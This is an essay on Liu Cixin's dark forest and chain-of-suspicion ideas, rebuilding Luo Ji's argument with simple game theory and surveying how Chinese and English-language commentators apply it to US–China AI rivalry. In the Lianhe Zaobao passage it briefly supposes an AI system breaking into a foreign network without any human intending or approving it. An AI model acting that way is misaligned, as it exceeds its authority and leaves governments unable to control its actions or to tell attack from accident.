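# Dark forest and chain-of-suspicion metaphors for US–China AI rivalry

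## What do "dark forest" and "chain of suspicion" mean in Liu Cixin's novels?

The dark forest is the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin's metaphor for a universe in which every civilisation hides, and destroys any other it finds, because it cannot know the other's intentions. The reasoning behind this is the chain of suspicion (猜疑链), in which A cannot know whether B is benign, whether B thinks A is benign, what B thinks A thinks, and so on without end. Commentators in China and the West have applied both terms to mistrust between the United States and China, most recently to their rivalry over artificial intelligence. How far the comparison holds depends on the assumptions behind the fictional argument, which needs more of them than its popular versions include.

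Liu's trilogy, *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, consists of *The Three-Body Problem*, *The Dark Forest* and *Death's End*; Chinese readers call the whole work *Three Body*. In it, the Trisolarans, a technologically far superior people whose planet moves unpredictably among three suns, learn that Earth exists and send an invasion fleet that will need centuries to arrive. Earth appoints four "Wallfacers" to plan a defence in secret. Three are eminent, but the fourth, Luo Ji, is an unambitious astronomer and sociologist who knows only that he is the one Wallfacer the Trisolarans want dead, not why he was chosen. The reason is a conversation he has with Ye Wenjie, the astrophysicist of the first book, in the prologue to *The Dark Forest*. She suggests a new subject to him, "cosmic sociology", the study of how civilisations behave towards one another across the universe.

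### Luo Ji's argument

Ye gives him two axioms, and tells him that he will need two further concepts to get anything out of them. In the wording that Quotewise's *Liu Cixin*, a collection of quotations, reproduces, the first axiom is "Survival is the primary need of civilization"; the second is that civilisation grows continuously while the total matter in the universe stays constant. Luo Ji works out the rest for himself. His reasoning comes to something like this:

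1. Survival is a civilisation's first need.
2. Civilisations keep growing, while the total matter in the universe stays constant.
3. No civilisation can tell whether another is benign, or what the other believes about it (the chain of suspicion).
4. A weak civilisation may suddenly overtake a strong one before the strong one can react (the technological explosion).
5. So a civilisation that discovers another can neither safely contact it nor safely ignore it.
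6. So it should hide, and strike first at any other whose position it learns.

A "benign" civilisation here is one that does not attack first, whether or not it is kind. Suppose A and B are both benign, and A has just discovered B. A cannot tell that B is benign. Even if it could, it would have to ask whether B thinks A is benign, since a frightened B might attack in what it regards as self-defence. And if B does think A is benign, B may still doubt whether A knows this. Zhang (2024) describes the same series of doubts in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, an essay on the trilogy and its political readers. The essay also includes the image that gives the theory its name, in which each civilisation is an armed hunter stalking through a dark forest.

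Luo Ji uses the chain of suspicion to explain why civilizations can't safely make friends, and the technological explosion to explain why they can't safely leave a primitive neighbour alone. Weakness doesn't protect a civilization from attack, because a neighbour that looks harmless in an old signal may be deadly by the time a reply reaches it. Humans acquired modern technology in about three centuries, a very short time on the scale of the universe.

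Distance slows down messages between civilisations, and Ye tells Luo Ji that it also filters out the inner complexity of each society, so a cosmic sociologist can treat civilisations almost as points. Luo Ji goes further and says of their conduct towards strangers, "They're all identical," regardless of their morals or political systems. Zhang compares this to neorealism, the school of international relations theory that explains what states do by the structure of the international system.

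### What each premise contributes

*Dark Forest Theory*, an essay on a researcher's personal blog, rebuilds Liu's argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It checks the formal steps in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. This guarantees that the conclusions follow from the model, but whether the model fits the novel, or anything else, is a matter of judgement.

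Its first result, proved by counterexample, is that the two axioms create pressure towards conflict but do not alone yield the dark forest. Two civilisations that put survival first and compete for finite matter can still live at peace if any one of four conditions holds: they can reliably check each other's intentions; an authority punishes whoever breaks an agreement; their defences are good enough to make first strikes fail; or contact is so quick and frequent that each side can answer the other's bad conduct in the next round.

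In the essay's version, putting survival first means that no other gain can make up for extinction. Without that assumption, a civilisation might accept a small risk of destruction for the benefits of contact, much as people accept a small risk of death when they drive to work. Finite matter gives civilisations a reason to attack. If matter were unlimited, one civilisation's growth would leave no less for the others, and the only remaining reason to attack would be fear of attack. That fear might still reinforce itself, but something would have to start it.

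The technological explosion puts a floor under the fear. Let p be the probability that a neighbour is hostile now, and γ the probability that a harmless neighbour turns into a lethal threat before anyone can check on it again. The probability of facing a threat is then

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ).

With p at 1 per cent and γ at 5 per cent, the risk π is about 6 per cent. Even if a neighbour is certainly harmless today (p = 0), the risk is still 5 per cent. One objection is that a neighbour could become able to destroy someone without becoming willing to. The essay acknowledges that treating the two as the same is an interpretation of the novel and does not follow from the explosion itself.

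It is harder to say what the chain of suspicion adds. In the popular understanding, doubt compounds. B may be a threat. If it is not, it may still strike because it fears A, and if it does not fear A, it may fear that A fears B. Suppose that at each link the chance of a frightened strike equals the level of fear already reached. If π is the initial probability that B is a threat, the probability that B attacks after n links is 1 − (1 − π)^(n+1). When π is 5 per cent, this probability rises to 43 per cent after ten links and 93 per cent after fifty. It approaches certainty for any π above zero.

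But the premises don't justify that supposition. Whether a frightened civilisation strikes depends on how likely a strike is to help. In the essay's model, a failed strike reveals the attacker and invites a strike in return, so a civilisation attacks only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is higher than, roughly, the chance that its own strike would fail. If strikes succeed 97 times in 100, a perceived 3 per cent risk of attack is enough, and among similar civilisations an initial suspicion of 5 per cent rises at once to certainty. If strikes succeed half the time, the perceived risk must reach 50 per cent, so an initial suspicion of 5 per cent stays at 5 per cent and the regress of doubts can continue indefinitely without anyone striking.

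So the argument also assumes, as Luo Ji's axioms do not, that first strikes take few resources and usually work. Both are true in the novels. SuperSummary's *Death's End*, a study guide, recounts a scene in which Sophon, the Trisolarans' envoy, explains that such strikes are casual and take few resources, and that whoever learns of an inhabited system destroys it and carries on.

Hiding is much easier to justify than striking first. A civilisation does better to keep quiet if the added chance of discovery, multiplied by the added danger once discovered and by the loss from extinction, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of hiding. If extinction counts as an enormous loss and at least some civilisations are hostile, that will nearly always be true, whatever the odds that a strike succeeds. A reader can therefore consistently accept the hiding and reject the striking, though people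 usually quote "hide and strike first" as a single conclusion.

### The exception for Earth

In the novel, Luo Ji exempts human beings on Earth from the dark forest. He explains that they belong to one species, have similar cultures and live close together, so communication ends the chain of suspicion after a link or two. In space, none of these conditions holds, so the chain continues.

The same premises explain the exception. Creatures who share a biology and much of a culture can interpret each other's behavior fairly well. If they also live close together, they get quick replies, so each can ask, watch what the other does, and ask again before either has changed much. Being close also makes a technological explosion less sudden, because a leap that takes decades seems sudden only to observers whose news is older than that.

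States on Earth face an older and milder problem, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. They also face arms races, in which rivals keep adding weapons in response to each other. Zhang calls the dark forest a more extreme version of the security dilemma, in which the stakes of uncertainty are so high that civilisations must avoid all contact. States cannot avoid contact, because everyone knows where they are, and they have mostly survived misjudging one another.

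Luo Ji's exception leaves open what sort of communication ends the chain of suspicion. By his own reasoning, words alone should not, since a hostile party can offer the same reassurances as a benign one. Verification is therefore important, because it lets one party check that another is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) draws four strategies from the trilogy. One is the safety notice in *Death's End*, by which a civilisation shows the rest of the universe that it is harmless. Since nobody would believe a message saying so, the notice has to be a physical fact that strangers can observe from far away. The civilisation slows the light around its own star until nothing inside, including weapons, can ever get out. This ends others' suspicion, but it also confines the civilisation permanently.

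### The dark battle

One episode in *The Dark Forest* seems to count against the exception, since the people in it have so much in common. A single small Trisolaran probe, the "droplet," destroys the human fleet in the Doomsday Battle. Zhang Beihai, a Chinese officer who foresaw the defeat, has already hijacked the warship *Natural Selection* and fled. The crews of four ships sent after him give up the chase when they learn of the fleet's destruction, and all five crews, of about 2,000 people each, set off into space together as Starship Earth.

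The new society does not last, because the ships don't have enough fuel and spare parts for all of them to reach another star. Each commander separately realizes that the best chance of survival is to destroy the other ships and take their supplies, and that the other commanders must have realized this too. Zhang Beihai is seconds from attacking when another ship hits *Natural Selection*, and he dies smiling, content that somebody will survive.

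These crews are of one species and one profession, share languages, and can talk by radio whenever they wish, but talking does not save them. Unlike countries on Earth, the ships are isolated and lack the supplies to keep everyone alive, and every crew knows it. A frank conversation would only have confirmed this. The battle therefore does not by itself show that Luo Ji was too hopeful about human beings. Scarcity gives every crew a reason to fire, and suspicion affects who fires first and when. Anyone who uses the dark battle as a model for two states has to show that the states are short of something only one of them can have, and mistrust alone does not establish that.

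Two other warships, *Bronze Age* and *Quantum*, escape the Doomsday Battle separately, and *Bronze Age* destroys *Quantum*. In *Death's End*, Earth lures *Bronze Age* home and arrests everyone on board. At the trial, one of its officers says that for humans lost in space "it takes only five minutes to reach totalitarianism".

### Deterrence and the Swordholder

Luo Ji eventually uses his theory to threaten the Trisolarans, telling them that he will broadcast their planet's position to the universe if they attack. Earth is so close to Trisolaris that the broadcast would expose both planets, and some unknown third party could be expected to destroy them. This threat, called dark forest deterrence, stops the invasion. *Death's End* (Liu, 2016) resumes the story half a century after the Doomsday Battle, when the threat still holds and Trisolaran knowledge has made Earth richer than ever.

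Only one person, the Swordholder, has the authority to carry out the threat by sending the broadcast. The Trisolarans study each candidate's character and calculate a "degree of deterrence", the probability that he or she would send it. Zhang reports scores of about 90 per cent for Luo Ji, the first Swordholder; 100 for Thomas Wade, a man of "absolute reason" and few scruples; and 10 for Cheng Xin, the aerospace engineer who succeeds Luo Ji. The Trisolarans attack as soon as Cheng takes over, and she doesn't send the broadcast because she is unwilling to destroy two worlds. A human ship in deep space later sends it. Three years and ten months after that, according to SuperSummary, a projectile strikes one of Trisolaris's suns and kills everything on the planet.

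This peace fits the dark forest theory rather badly, though later writers often treat it as part of the theory. Deterrence works only if the Trisolarans can receive a threat, understand it, and judge the person who makes it, and they judge Cheng Xin correctly. By then the two sides have lived with each other for decades, exchanged knowledge, and learned a great deal about each other's intentions. They are much more like two nuclear powers than two hunters in the dark, as Zhang suggests when she notes that neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz thought mutually assured destruction was stabilising. The theory better describes the strangers who would hear the broadcast. The peace is weak because it rests only on the Trisolarans' estimate of one person's will, and that estimate changes overnight.

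### What Liu has said about human affairs

Liu has mostly limited the theory to outer space. In a postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, quoted in Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism*, he says humanity should be vigilant towards the universe and ready to assume the worst of anyone out there, but should "build up the trust and understanding between the different peoples" on Earth. In *The Worst of All Possible Universes*, an essay for English-speaking readers, Liu (2014) says that he imagined the worst universe in the hope that people would strive for the best Earth. He also mentions, without complaint, that Chinese internet entrepreneurs had adopted the dark forest as a metaphor for competition between their companies. The state newspaper China Daily describes how closely the idea resembles the realist view that states compete because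 they fear each other's power, but reports that Liu does not think the dark forest problem dominates relations between states.

In an interview, Liu gave a reason consistent with Luo Ji's. He said that even an old civilisation that had achieved peace at home might still act as a hunter abroad, because it would know how hard it is to understand anyone across cosmic distances. On this account, a civilisation need not be malicious to act as a hunter.

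His evidence for the dark universe, however, comes from Earth. In the same postscript he observes that people have stepped onto another continent and destroyed the kindred civilisations there through warfare and disease. In the 2014 essay he answers the Canadian novelist Robert Sawyer, who had attributed the trilogy's bleakness to Chinese history, by comparing humanity's place in the universe to that of the indigenous peoples of Canada before the European colonists came. Colonists and colonised belonged to the same species, so if their history is a fair sample of the dark forest, shared biology is not enough to keep people out of it. The exception for Earth must then rest mainly on regular communication and the absence of an overwhelming gap in power.

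Liu has also applied the axiom about survival to human politics, and Zhang collects several of his remarks. Liu has called Cheng Xin selfish because she protects her own peace of conscience without caring about the consequences. In a public conversation with the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan, he asked whether Jiang would eat the woman chairing the event to survive if the three of them were the last people alive. Jiang said no, and Liu called the answer irresponsible. Liu has also defended the Chinese government by arguing that loosening up the country even a little would have terrifying consequences. He denies that his fiction is a disguised criticism of the present, and he does not say in any of these remarks that nations should treat each other as hunters do. But the remarks suggest that he finds the reasoning of the dark battle more persuasive for people in extreme danger than his hopes for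 trust between peoples would lead one to expect.

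## How do Chinese commentators apply the metaphor to the United States and to AI?

Chinese readers were comparing the United States to Trisolaris well before an AI race became a common worry. Much of Zhang's essay is about how Chinese internet users apply the trilogy, especially the "industrial party" (工业党), an online current of technology nationalists rather than a political organisation. Its adherents believe that technology determines the course of history and that technologically advanced countries permanently threaten the survival of backward ones. They regard moral objections to this outlook as sentimental. The trilogy's plot, in which an advanced planet sets out to conquer a backward one, fits these beliefs well.

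### The Zhihu thread

Zhang's main evidence about foreign relations is a thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with the industrial party. In the thread, users explain why humanity chose Cheng Xin as Swordholder. According to Zhang, the most upvoted answers all cast Earth as China and Trisolaris as the United States. One of them, with more than 80,000 votes, came from the official account of the Communist Youth League.

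Users in the thread liken Luo Ji's deterrence to Mao Zedong's thinking about nuclear weapons. In their telling, humanity undervalued Luo Ji and preferred Cheng because the Trisolarans had come to dominate its culture and were pursuing "peaceful evolution", the Communist Party's name for a supposed Western strategy of undermining socialist states from within. Another answer, with more than 15,000 upvotes, sarcastically describes how people came to see the Trisolarans as the "beacon of civilisation", a phrase that alludes to some Chinese liberals' admiration for the United States. These people also decide that dictators invented the warning that the Trisolarans will never give up their will to destroy humanity. Mao said much the same of the imperialists. (Zhang also describes a wider quarrel over Cheng herself, whom many fans treat as a caricature of Western progressives.)

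The lesson Zhang draws from these answers is that a nation should never take peace for granted, always put military strength first, and watch for a technologically superior enemy whose culture is also attractive. This has little to do with the chain of suspicion, which arises because Luo Ji's hunters cannot tell what the others intend. The Zhihu writers are sure that the United States is hostile and that only the naive doubt it.

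The difference matters for policy. If China does not know whether the United States is benign, it has reason to seek evidence about American intentions and arrangements that supply it. But it will see friendly words from Washington as more peaceful evolution if it already knows that the United States is hostile. The Zhihu writers have taken the Swordholder plot from the novels, in which the enemy is known and the danger is that the public forgets why it needs a deterrent. In the answers Zhang describes, they recommend arming and staying alert, but none recommends striking first, which makes their conclusion milder than Luo Ji's about the universe.

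It is hard to say how many people think this way. The votes show that a great many Zhihu users approved of an answer or enjoyed it, as Zhang did with some of them, but not how many readers disagreed. People who open a thread about a character in a novel, on a site that technology nationalists like, also do not represent the Chinese public. The Youth League's answer is more significant in one respect, because an official body chose to make the comparison in public. But it is still a social media post about a novel, and a poor guide to what the government believes about American intentions.

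Zhang reports that many readers on social media cite the dark forest as a self-evident truth, but she chose her examples to show how the rhetoric works and does not claim to have measured opinion. At the end of the essay she warns against mistaking this rhetoric for a uniquely "Chinese view of the world". Neorealism, which she finds very close to Luo Ji's reasoning, came from the United States, and critics within China have attacked the trilogy for its social Darwinism. She also notes that American conservatives use the image of a Chinese threat against domestic opponents, much as Chinese nationalists use the image of a Western one.

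### The trilogy and AI

Zhang dates the thread to 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. Few published works in Chinese seem to describe the AI race as a dark forest. Chinese authors do connect the trilogy with AI, but mostly to make points unrelated to the United States.

Liu himself is the most prominent of these commentators. Global Times' *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* reports an interview he gave to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, twenty years after *The Three-Body Problem* began serialization. Liu calls AI a philosophical "other", like aliens in the universe. He says that if AI crosses the singularity, the point at which it surpasses human abilities, while humans remain as they are, AI becomes the alien and survival becomes the first question. This is close to the first axiom of cosmic sociology, but it puts China and the United States on the same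 side, as humans facing AI.

"If we cannot beat it, we can join it," Liu says of AI, with brain–computer interfaces in mind. He does not conclude that China must race or that it must talk. He also suspects that the usual story, in which AI suddenly surpasses people and transforms every political and economic system, is too simple. That sudden leap is the nearest equivalent of the technological explosion, an idea Liu's novels made famous, and anyone applying the dark forest to the AI race would need to assume it.

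Two other writers draw on the Trisolarans, whose minds are open to one another. Wu Zhongliang (2024), who works at an earthquake research institute in Beijing, discusses two of their features in *“三体文明”的两个特点及其对科学发展的启示* (Two Features of "Trisolaran Civilisation" and Their Lessons for Science), published in the Journal of Engineering Studies. Trisolarans communicate directly, with no language to filter their thoughts, and they have excellent technology despite a terrible environment. Wu argues that the first feature helps explain the second, and that some form of AI might allow both to emerge spontaneously. Wu is writing about communication among scientists, not states, but one could extend the idea to rival states, because beings who cannot conceal their thoughts from each other have no chain of suspicion among themselves. Changkun Ou (2026), in *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent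 Minds in the LLM Era*, a post on a personal blog, applies the contrast between open Trisolaran minds and secretive Wallfacers to the era of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

It is unclear why so few authors have gone from "the United States is Trisolaris" to "the AI race is a dark forest". Forum posts are harder to survey than articles, and given what Zhang found on Zhihu, the comparison may well be more common there. Another possible reason is that the analogy no longer fits so well. The analogy in the Zhihu answers depends on China being Earth, the side that is far behind. Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing. In *中美AI博弈* (The US–China AI Contest), Li describes the two countries as leading the field side by side, at the same stage of development. If Li is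 right, neither country is in Earth's position.

### Metaphors from Mao's wars

Writers who want China to compete hard can use other metaphors, and some of the best known come from the Chinese revolution. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng proposes "encircling the cities from the countryside", after Mao's strategy of building up rural bases before taking the towns. Di wants the state to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure early in the competition so that as many countries as possible adopt Chinese AI. This is an argument for racing to win users, so it treats most countries as potential customers, while the dark forest metaphor treats every other party as a potential killer.

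Jin Canrong (2026), an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, describes a "strategic stalemate" between China and the United States in *指西方病了中國崛起了* (The West Is Sick and China Has Risen), a lecture first published by the nationalist news site Guancha. Mao used the phrase for the middle phase of a long war, when the weaker side has stopped retreating but cannot yet win. Jin expects the contest to depend on how well each country develops at home, how it does in new industries such as AI, and how many friends it has abroad. By his figures, China's manufacturing sector is about 2.59 times the size of America's. Jin evidently thinks China's position will improve with time, so a stalemate of this kind favours patience, and there is no point at which China would have to strike before it was too late.

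Jin also finds signs of American fear reassuring, though by Luo Ji's logic of the chain of suspicion they should be alarming. He refers to a new nuclear strategy document, drafted under the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby, which he says prepares for the use of short-range nuclear weapons in a regional conflict with China or Russia. He takes it as a sign that the Americans have lost confidence in fighting China by conventional means and are trying to scare people.

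Guancha's own account of the AI rivalry has a similar gap. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, opens by saying that Chinese AI models have brought American political and technology circles close to panic. The introduction then describes a campaign to contain Chinese industry, from the restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei in Donald Trump's first term, through Joe Biden's "small yard, high fence" policy of tightly guarding a few technologies, to reports that the second Trump administration has considered banning large Chinese models altogether. This covers only one link in the chain of suspicion. The introduction makes a claim about American intentions and mentions American fear, but does not discuss what that fear might lead the United States to do next or how China could reduce it.

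### Symbiotic competition and types of risk

Cai Cuihong's academic work addresses a different metaphor, the "Thucydides trap". This is the American political scientist Graham Allison's hypothesis, named after the Greek historian, that a rising power and the ruling power it threatens to displace are liable to go to war. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* (Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?), Cai argues that AI pushes the United States and China both towards war and away from it.

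Cai argues that AI pushes the United States and China towards conflict through its enabling effect. It makes states stronger militarily and economically and better at strategic governance, which gives them more reason to compete for technical resources, control over standards, and influence over how people understand events. But AI also has a disruptive effect that pushes the two countries away from conflict. It blurs the boundaries of war, gives non-state actors more power, deepens economic and security interdependence, and encourages engineers and researchers to work together across borders. Cai derives three restraints on conflict from these changes: the two economies share supply chains that neither can easily leave, both countries face some of the same dangers, and a transnational technical community acts as a buffer between them. Cai calls the result "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争),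 a rivalry that keeps the tension of a power transition but is unlikely to become pure confrontation.

None of these restraints exists in the dark forest, where civilisations do not trade, face no danger that they could reduce together, and have no scientists in common. So if Cai is right, the comparison fails. But some of the restraints are less secure than others. The American policies that Guancha lists are attempts to loosen the economic ties, so that restraint may not last. Some of the disruptive effects also do not seem to reduce conflict. If nobody can tell where peace ends and war begins, or whether a state or a private group carried out an attack, each government has more reason to be suspicious. Cai's argument is stronger on shared danger, which would remain even if trade ended.

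Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论* (Beyond Dualism), rejects the choice between competition and cooperation altogether. Qi, an associate professor at Peking University, classifies AI relations between countries by two properties of the risk involved. One is its level. Military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data carry high risks, with large and direct losses if something goes wrong, while commercial and social services carry lower and more controllable ones. The other is how easily people can identify the risk. Technical faults are usually identifiable, but complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are not. Combining these, Qi arrives at four types of relation:

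- regulation and prevention (监管防控)
- coordinated development (协同发展)
- racing and confrontation (竞赛对抗)
- cautious separation (谨慎隔离)

Qi applies the scheme to five cases: competition in military modernisation, risk control in the nuclear domain, cooperation in green industry, the race over large language models, and managing the energy that computing consumes. Two countries can therefore be in several of these relations at once. They might race to build better language models while both working to control the risks of AI in the nuclear domain. In Luo Ji's universe, by contrast, only one relation is possible, in which the risk is always high and never identifiable.

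Qi also identifies a source of friction that is missing from the novels. Parties that disagree about how high a risk is will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate and what precautions they take. If one government treats a language model as a weapon and the other treats it as a consumer product, the first will see the second as careless, and the second will see the first as looking for an excuse to restrict trade, even if neither has a hostile purpose. Better information about each other's motives would help only a little, because they disagree about the technology. This disagreement also makes Qi's scheme harder to apply. The same model can answer customers' questions and search for weaknesses in a power grid, so the two governments may disagree about which type of relation they are in.

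Li Yan argues that the United States and China should talk because the technology is so uncertain. Nobody knows the limits of large models, whether they lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), or what form the dangers will take. Li adds that a serious accident would harm everyone and that no country has much room for trial and error. In Luo Ji's argument, contact is dangerous because the hunters are ignorant of each other, whereas Li is describing ignorance about the technology, which both countries share and could reduce by exchanging information.

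Li expects the competition to continue and proposes limits to keep it "benign". Li wants each country to innovate without cutting off the other's supplies, limits on military uses, open crisis channels, and multilateral rules that cap the rivalry's intensity. Li thinks this depends partly on whether the United States can give up zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. The dark forest also starts from a zero-sum premise, that the quantity of matter is fixed, so Li's criticism of Washington would apply equally to Chinese commentators who quote Luo Ji as an authority.

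Some scholars distrust borrowed comparisons in general. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Getting Past the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy), identify two mistakes in treating AI like nuclear weapons. One is to class both as disruptive technologies and overlook how differently they work. The other is to treat the United States and China like the United States and the Soviet Union, which leaves out everyone else. Applying the Zhihu thread to AI would repeat both mistakes, since the thread rests on a parallel with Mao's nuclear thinking and reduces the world to two planets.

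These scholars mostly advise China to compete and cooperate at the same time. Cai wants China to improve its own technology, take part in global governance and deepen international collaboration, so that it builds a lasting advantage while remaining entangled with its rival. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (The New Stage of US–China AI Competition under Trump 2.0), vary the advice by field. They say the two countries should manage competition in basic research, study risks together, complement each other in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis control in security. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国专家：五年后人们或不再讨论美中对抗* quotes Jia Qingguo of Peking University from a forum in Singapore. He calls the competition fierce and also says that both countries have a duty to lead in writing international rules.

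This agreement is evidence of what respectable scholars publish, and perhaps less of what officials privately think. The state's social science fund supports the projects behind both Cai's article and the one by Su and Jia, and scholars with that funding have little reason to write that trust between the two countries is impossible when Beijing has agreed to talks on AI. Dismissing their arguments for that reason would be too cynical, but their tone is not a reliable measure of how much mistrust there is.

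### Suspicion without the dark forest

Chinese writing about AI does discuss the problem that the chain of suspicion describes, usually in the vocabulary of strategic studies. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (How American AI Armament Affects US–China Strategic Stability), come closest to Luo Ji's conclusion about striking first. They argue that the United States is letting AI spread from conventional weapons into nuclear ones, which makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely in a crisis and may also set off an arms race in which each side knows less about what the other has. They recommend that China build up its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules and looking for common ground with Washington. One objection is that these Chinese forces would alarm the Americans for the same reasons. This is the ordinary security dilemma, and the risk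 of pre-emption that Ding and Jiang describe makes it more acute.

*防止一场人工智能世界大战* (Preventing an AI World War), an opinion article by Yang Song and Zhang Huyue in the Singaporean Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, treats the two countries more symmetrically. It points out that attack is much easier than defence in cyberspace, so even the country with the best AI will remain vulnerable. Both countries therefore have a strong reason to leave each other's banks, communications and power grids alone. But a country that suffers harm may be unable to tell whether the other intended it, since an AI system might break into a foreign network without any human intending or approving the attack. Repeated dealings may teach both sides restraint, but the ambiguity could also provoke retaliation or provide cover for a deliberate attack.

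This problem is harder than Luo Ji's in one respect, because the other side's intentions can remain uncertain even after an attack, whereas a strike in the novels at least proves that somebody chose to strike. Yang and Zhang Huyue nevertheless favour mutual restraint, and cite the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial gain. Security companies recorded far fewer attacks by groups in China afterwards. Yang and Zhang concede that the decline had started before the agreement and may be partly due to a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies, so the precedent is encouraging but not strong.

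Proposals for restraint also arouse suspicion. In September 2026, after the heads of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, Leia Wang, a scholar affiliated with the Carnegie Endowment, said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that China's government had rejected calls to slow down and regarded them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Beijing had some grounds for this view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that the United States and its partners should keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they would have time to slow down safely. Chinese officials could therefore see from his public statements that his plan depended on China staying behind.

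## How do English-language commentators apply it to the AI race?

Beijing read Amodei correctly and still distrusted him, so a clearer statement of his plan would probably not have helped. Jersey Lee makes a similar point about US–China relations as a whole in *Are Beijing and Washington testing the dark forest hypothesis?*, published in 2024 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Lee does not mention AI, but if he is right, even frank talks about AI will do little to reduce suspicion.

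### Lee on understanding and distrust

Lee accepts the obvious objection to the metaphor, which is that China and the United States are not light years apart, have talked for decades, and have both chosen not to shoot first. According to Luo Ji's account of human beings, this much communication should have ended the chain of suspicion. Lee thinks this communication has not produced trust and may even be pushing the two countries apart.

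On the Chinese side, Lee argues, leaders believe that the United States wants to contain their country and perhaps start a "colour revolution", a popular uprising that would bring down the government. He thinks they have grounds for this, since the United States has done it to adversaries and even to allies. Even if an American government preferred to leave a dictatorship alone, American campaign groups would probably act, and many Americans would support regime change in China if the chance arose. He concludes that the United States can't reassure China without a radical change in American ideology.

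China's leaders say they don't seek hegemony, but Americans can't tell whether they mean it because the Chinese elite debates policy behind closed doors. Lee adds that China calls territorial integrity a basic principle but took no action against Russia for violating another country's territory, which made Americans trust Chinese statements even less. He concludes that only wiretaps on the Chinese leadership or unprecedented political reform would settle American doubts. If each leadership understands the other well, it also knows that the other has good reason to distrust it, which makes matters worse.

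Only the American half of this distrust is really a dark forest problem. In Lee's account, Americans cannot tell what China's leaders intend, while the Chinese understand American intentions fairly well and dislike them. The Zhihu writers see the United States in much the same way, though Lee puts it more carefully. More information would not change this Chinese view, because Washington would have to change what Americans do, or at least what they would do given the chance. Lee treats both halves as one "vicious cycle", which makes the distrust seem more uniform than his own evidence suggests.

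Lee argues persuasively that one country can know another well and still not trust it. He describes a case in which accurate knowledge produces fear, whereas people who recommend dialogue often assume that fear comes from ignorance. His claim that neither the United States nor China can do anything about the distrust is much weaker. Their political systems were at least as different in the 1970s and 1980s, when the two governments cooperated against the Soviet Union, so that difference alone cannot determine how much they distrust each other. Lee could answer that a common enemy held them together, but that would mean distrust depends on circumstances as well as political systems.

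Lee also moves too quickly from distrust of a country's ultimate aims to distrust of its particular promises. A Chinese official may be certain that many Americans would welcome the fall of the Communist Party and still believe an American commitment on some narrow military use of AI, if China could detect a breach. An agreement would require only confidence in that commitment. Lee presumably sees some value in contact, since his Lowy Institute biography describes him as a journalist in China who also works on Track II diplomacy (meetings of scholars and former officials who have no authority to bind their governments).

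### Riley's dark model theory

Lee ends by suggesting that time may solve the problem. Patience is harder to recommend if one country might soon gain a permanent lead. This possibility is central to *The Dark Forest of AI Cooperation*, which Chris Riley published on 26 July 2026 in his newsletter, AxR Lab Updates, which is mostly about whether machines could be conscious. Riley asks why governments find it so hard to share AI.

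He begins with the case for sharing. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. One country's use of published weights leaves no less for anyone else. If governments agreed to share weights and safety tools, and not to hoard chips and rare earths, which do run short, everyone would be better off. Riley calls himself an optimist but does not expect this to happen. He is equally doubtful about the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries led by China had just joined, because he regards it as a counterweight to Western interests. To explain his pessimism he adapts Liu's two axioms and two concepts into what he calls a "dark model theory":

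| | Dark forest | Dark model theory |
|---|---|---|
| First axiom | Survival is a civilisation's first need. | Security is a state's first need. |
| Second axiom | Civilisations keep growing, while the total matter in the universe stays constant. | A state's security depends, or seems to depend, on constant growth in AI capability, and states compete for the key inputs. |
| Chain of suspicion | No civilisation can tell whether another is benign, or what the other believes about it. | Even a country inclined to share its AI finds it hard to share with one that won't share back. |
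| Technological explosion | A weak civilisation may overtake a strong one before the strong one can react. | Many people believe that AI will eventually improve itself better than humans can. |

Each change makes the theory more realistic but weakens its conclusion. Survival in the novels is all or nothing, but security comes in degrees, and states regularly give up a little of it for trade or good relations with their neighbours. The matter in Liu's universe is fixed, whereas the inputs to AI are scarce but can be increased, because companies can build more chip factories and power stations.

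Riley's third element keeps the name "chain of suspicion" but describes a different problem. Luo Ji's regress can trap two benign civilisations, whereas in Riley's version a country holds back because the other side may take what it shares and give nothing in return. This can happen without any uncertainty, most obviously when a country *knows* that the other won't share. People usually deal with free riding by making the exchange conditional, so that each side releases something only when the other does. This is difficult with published weights, because publishing them shares them with everybody.

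The fourth element is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and progress feeds on itself. Riley doubts that it will happen but argues that governments will act on the belief that it might. This seems right, and it means he doesn't need to prove that it will happen. But it also makes his pessimism depend on a belief that could change. Recent progress has been fast, but it has happened in public view and has not looked much like a sudden leap. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* cites research by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable American ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

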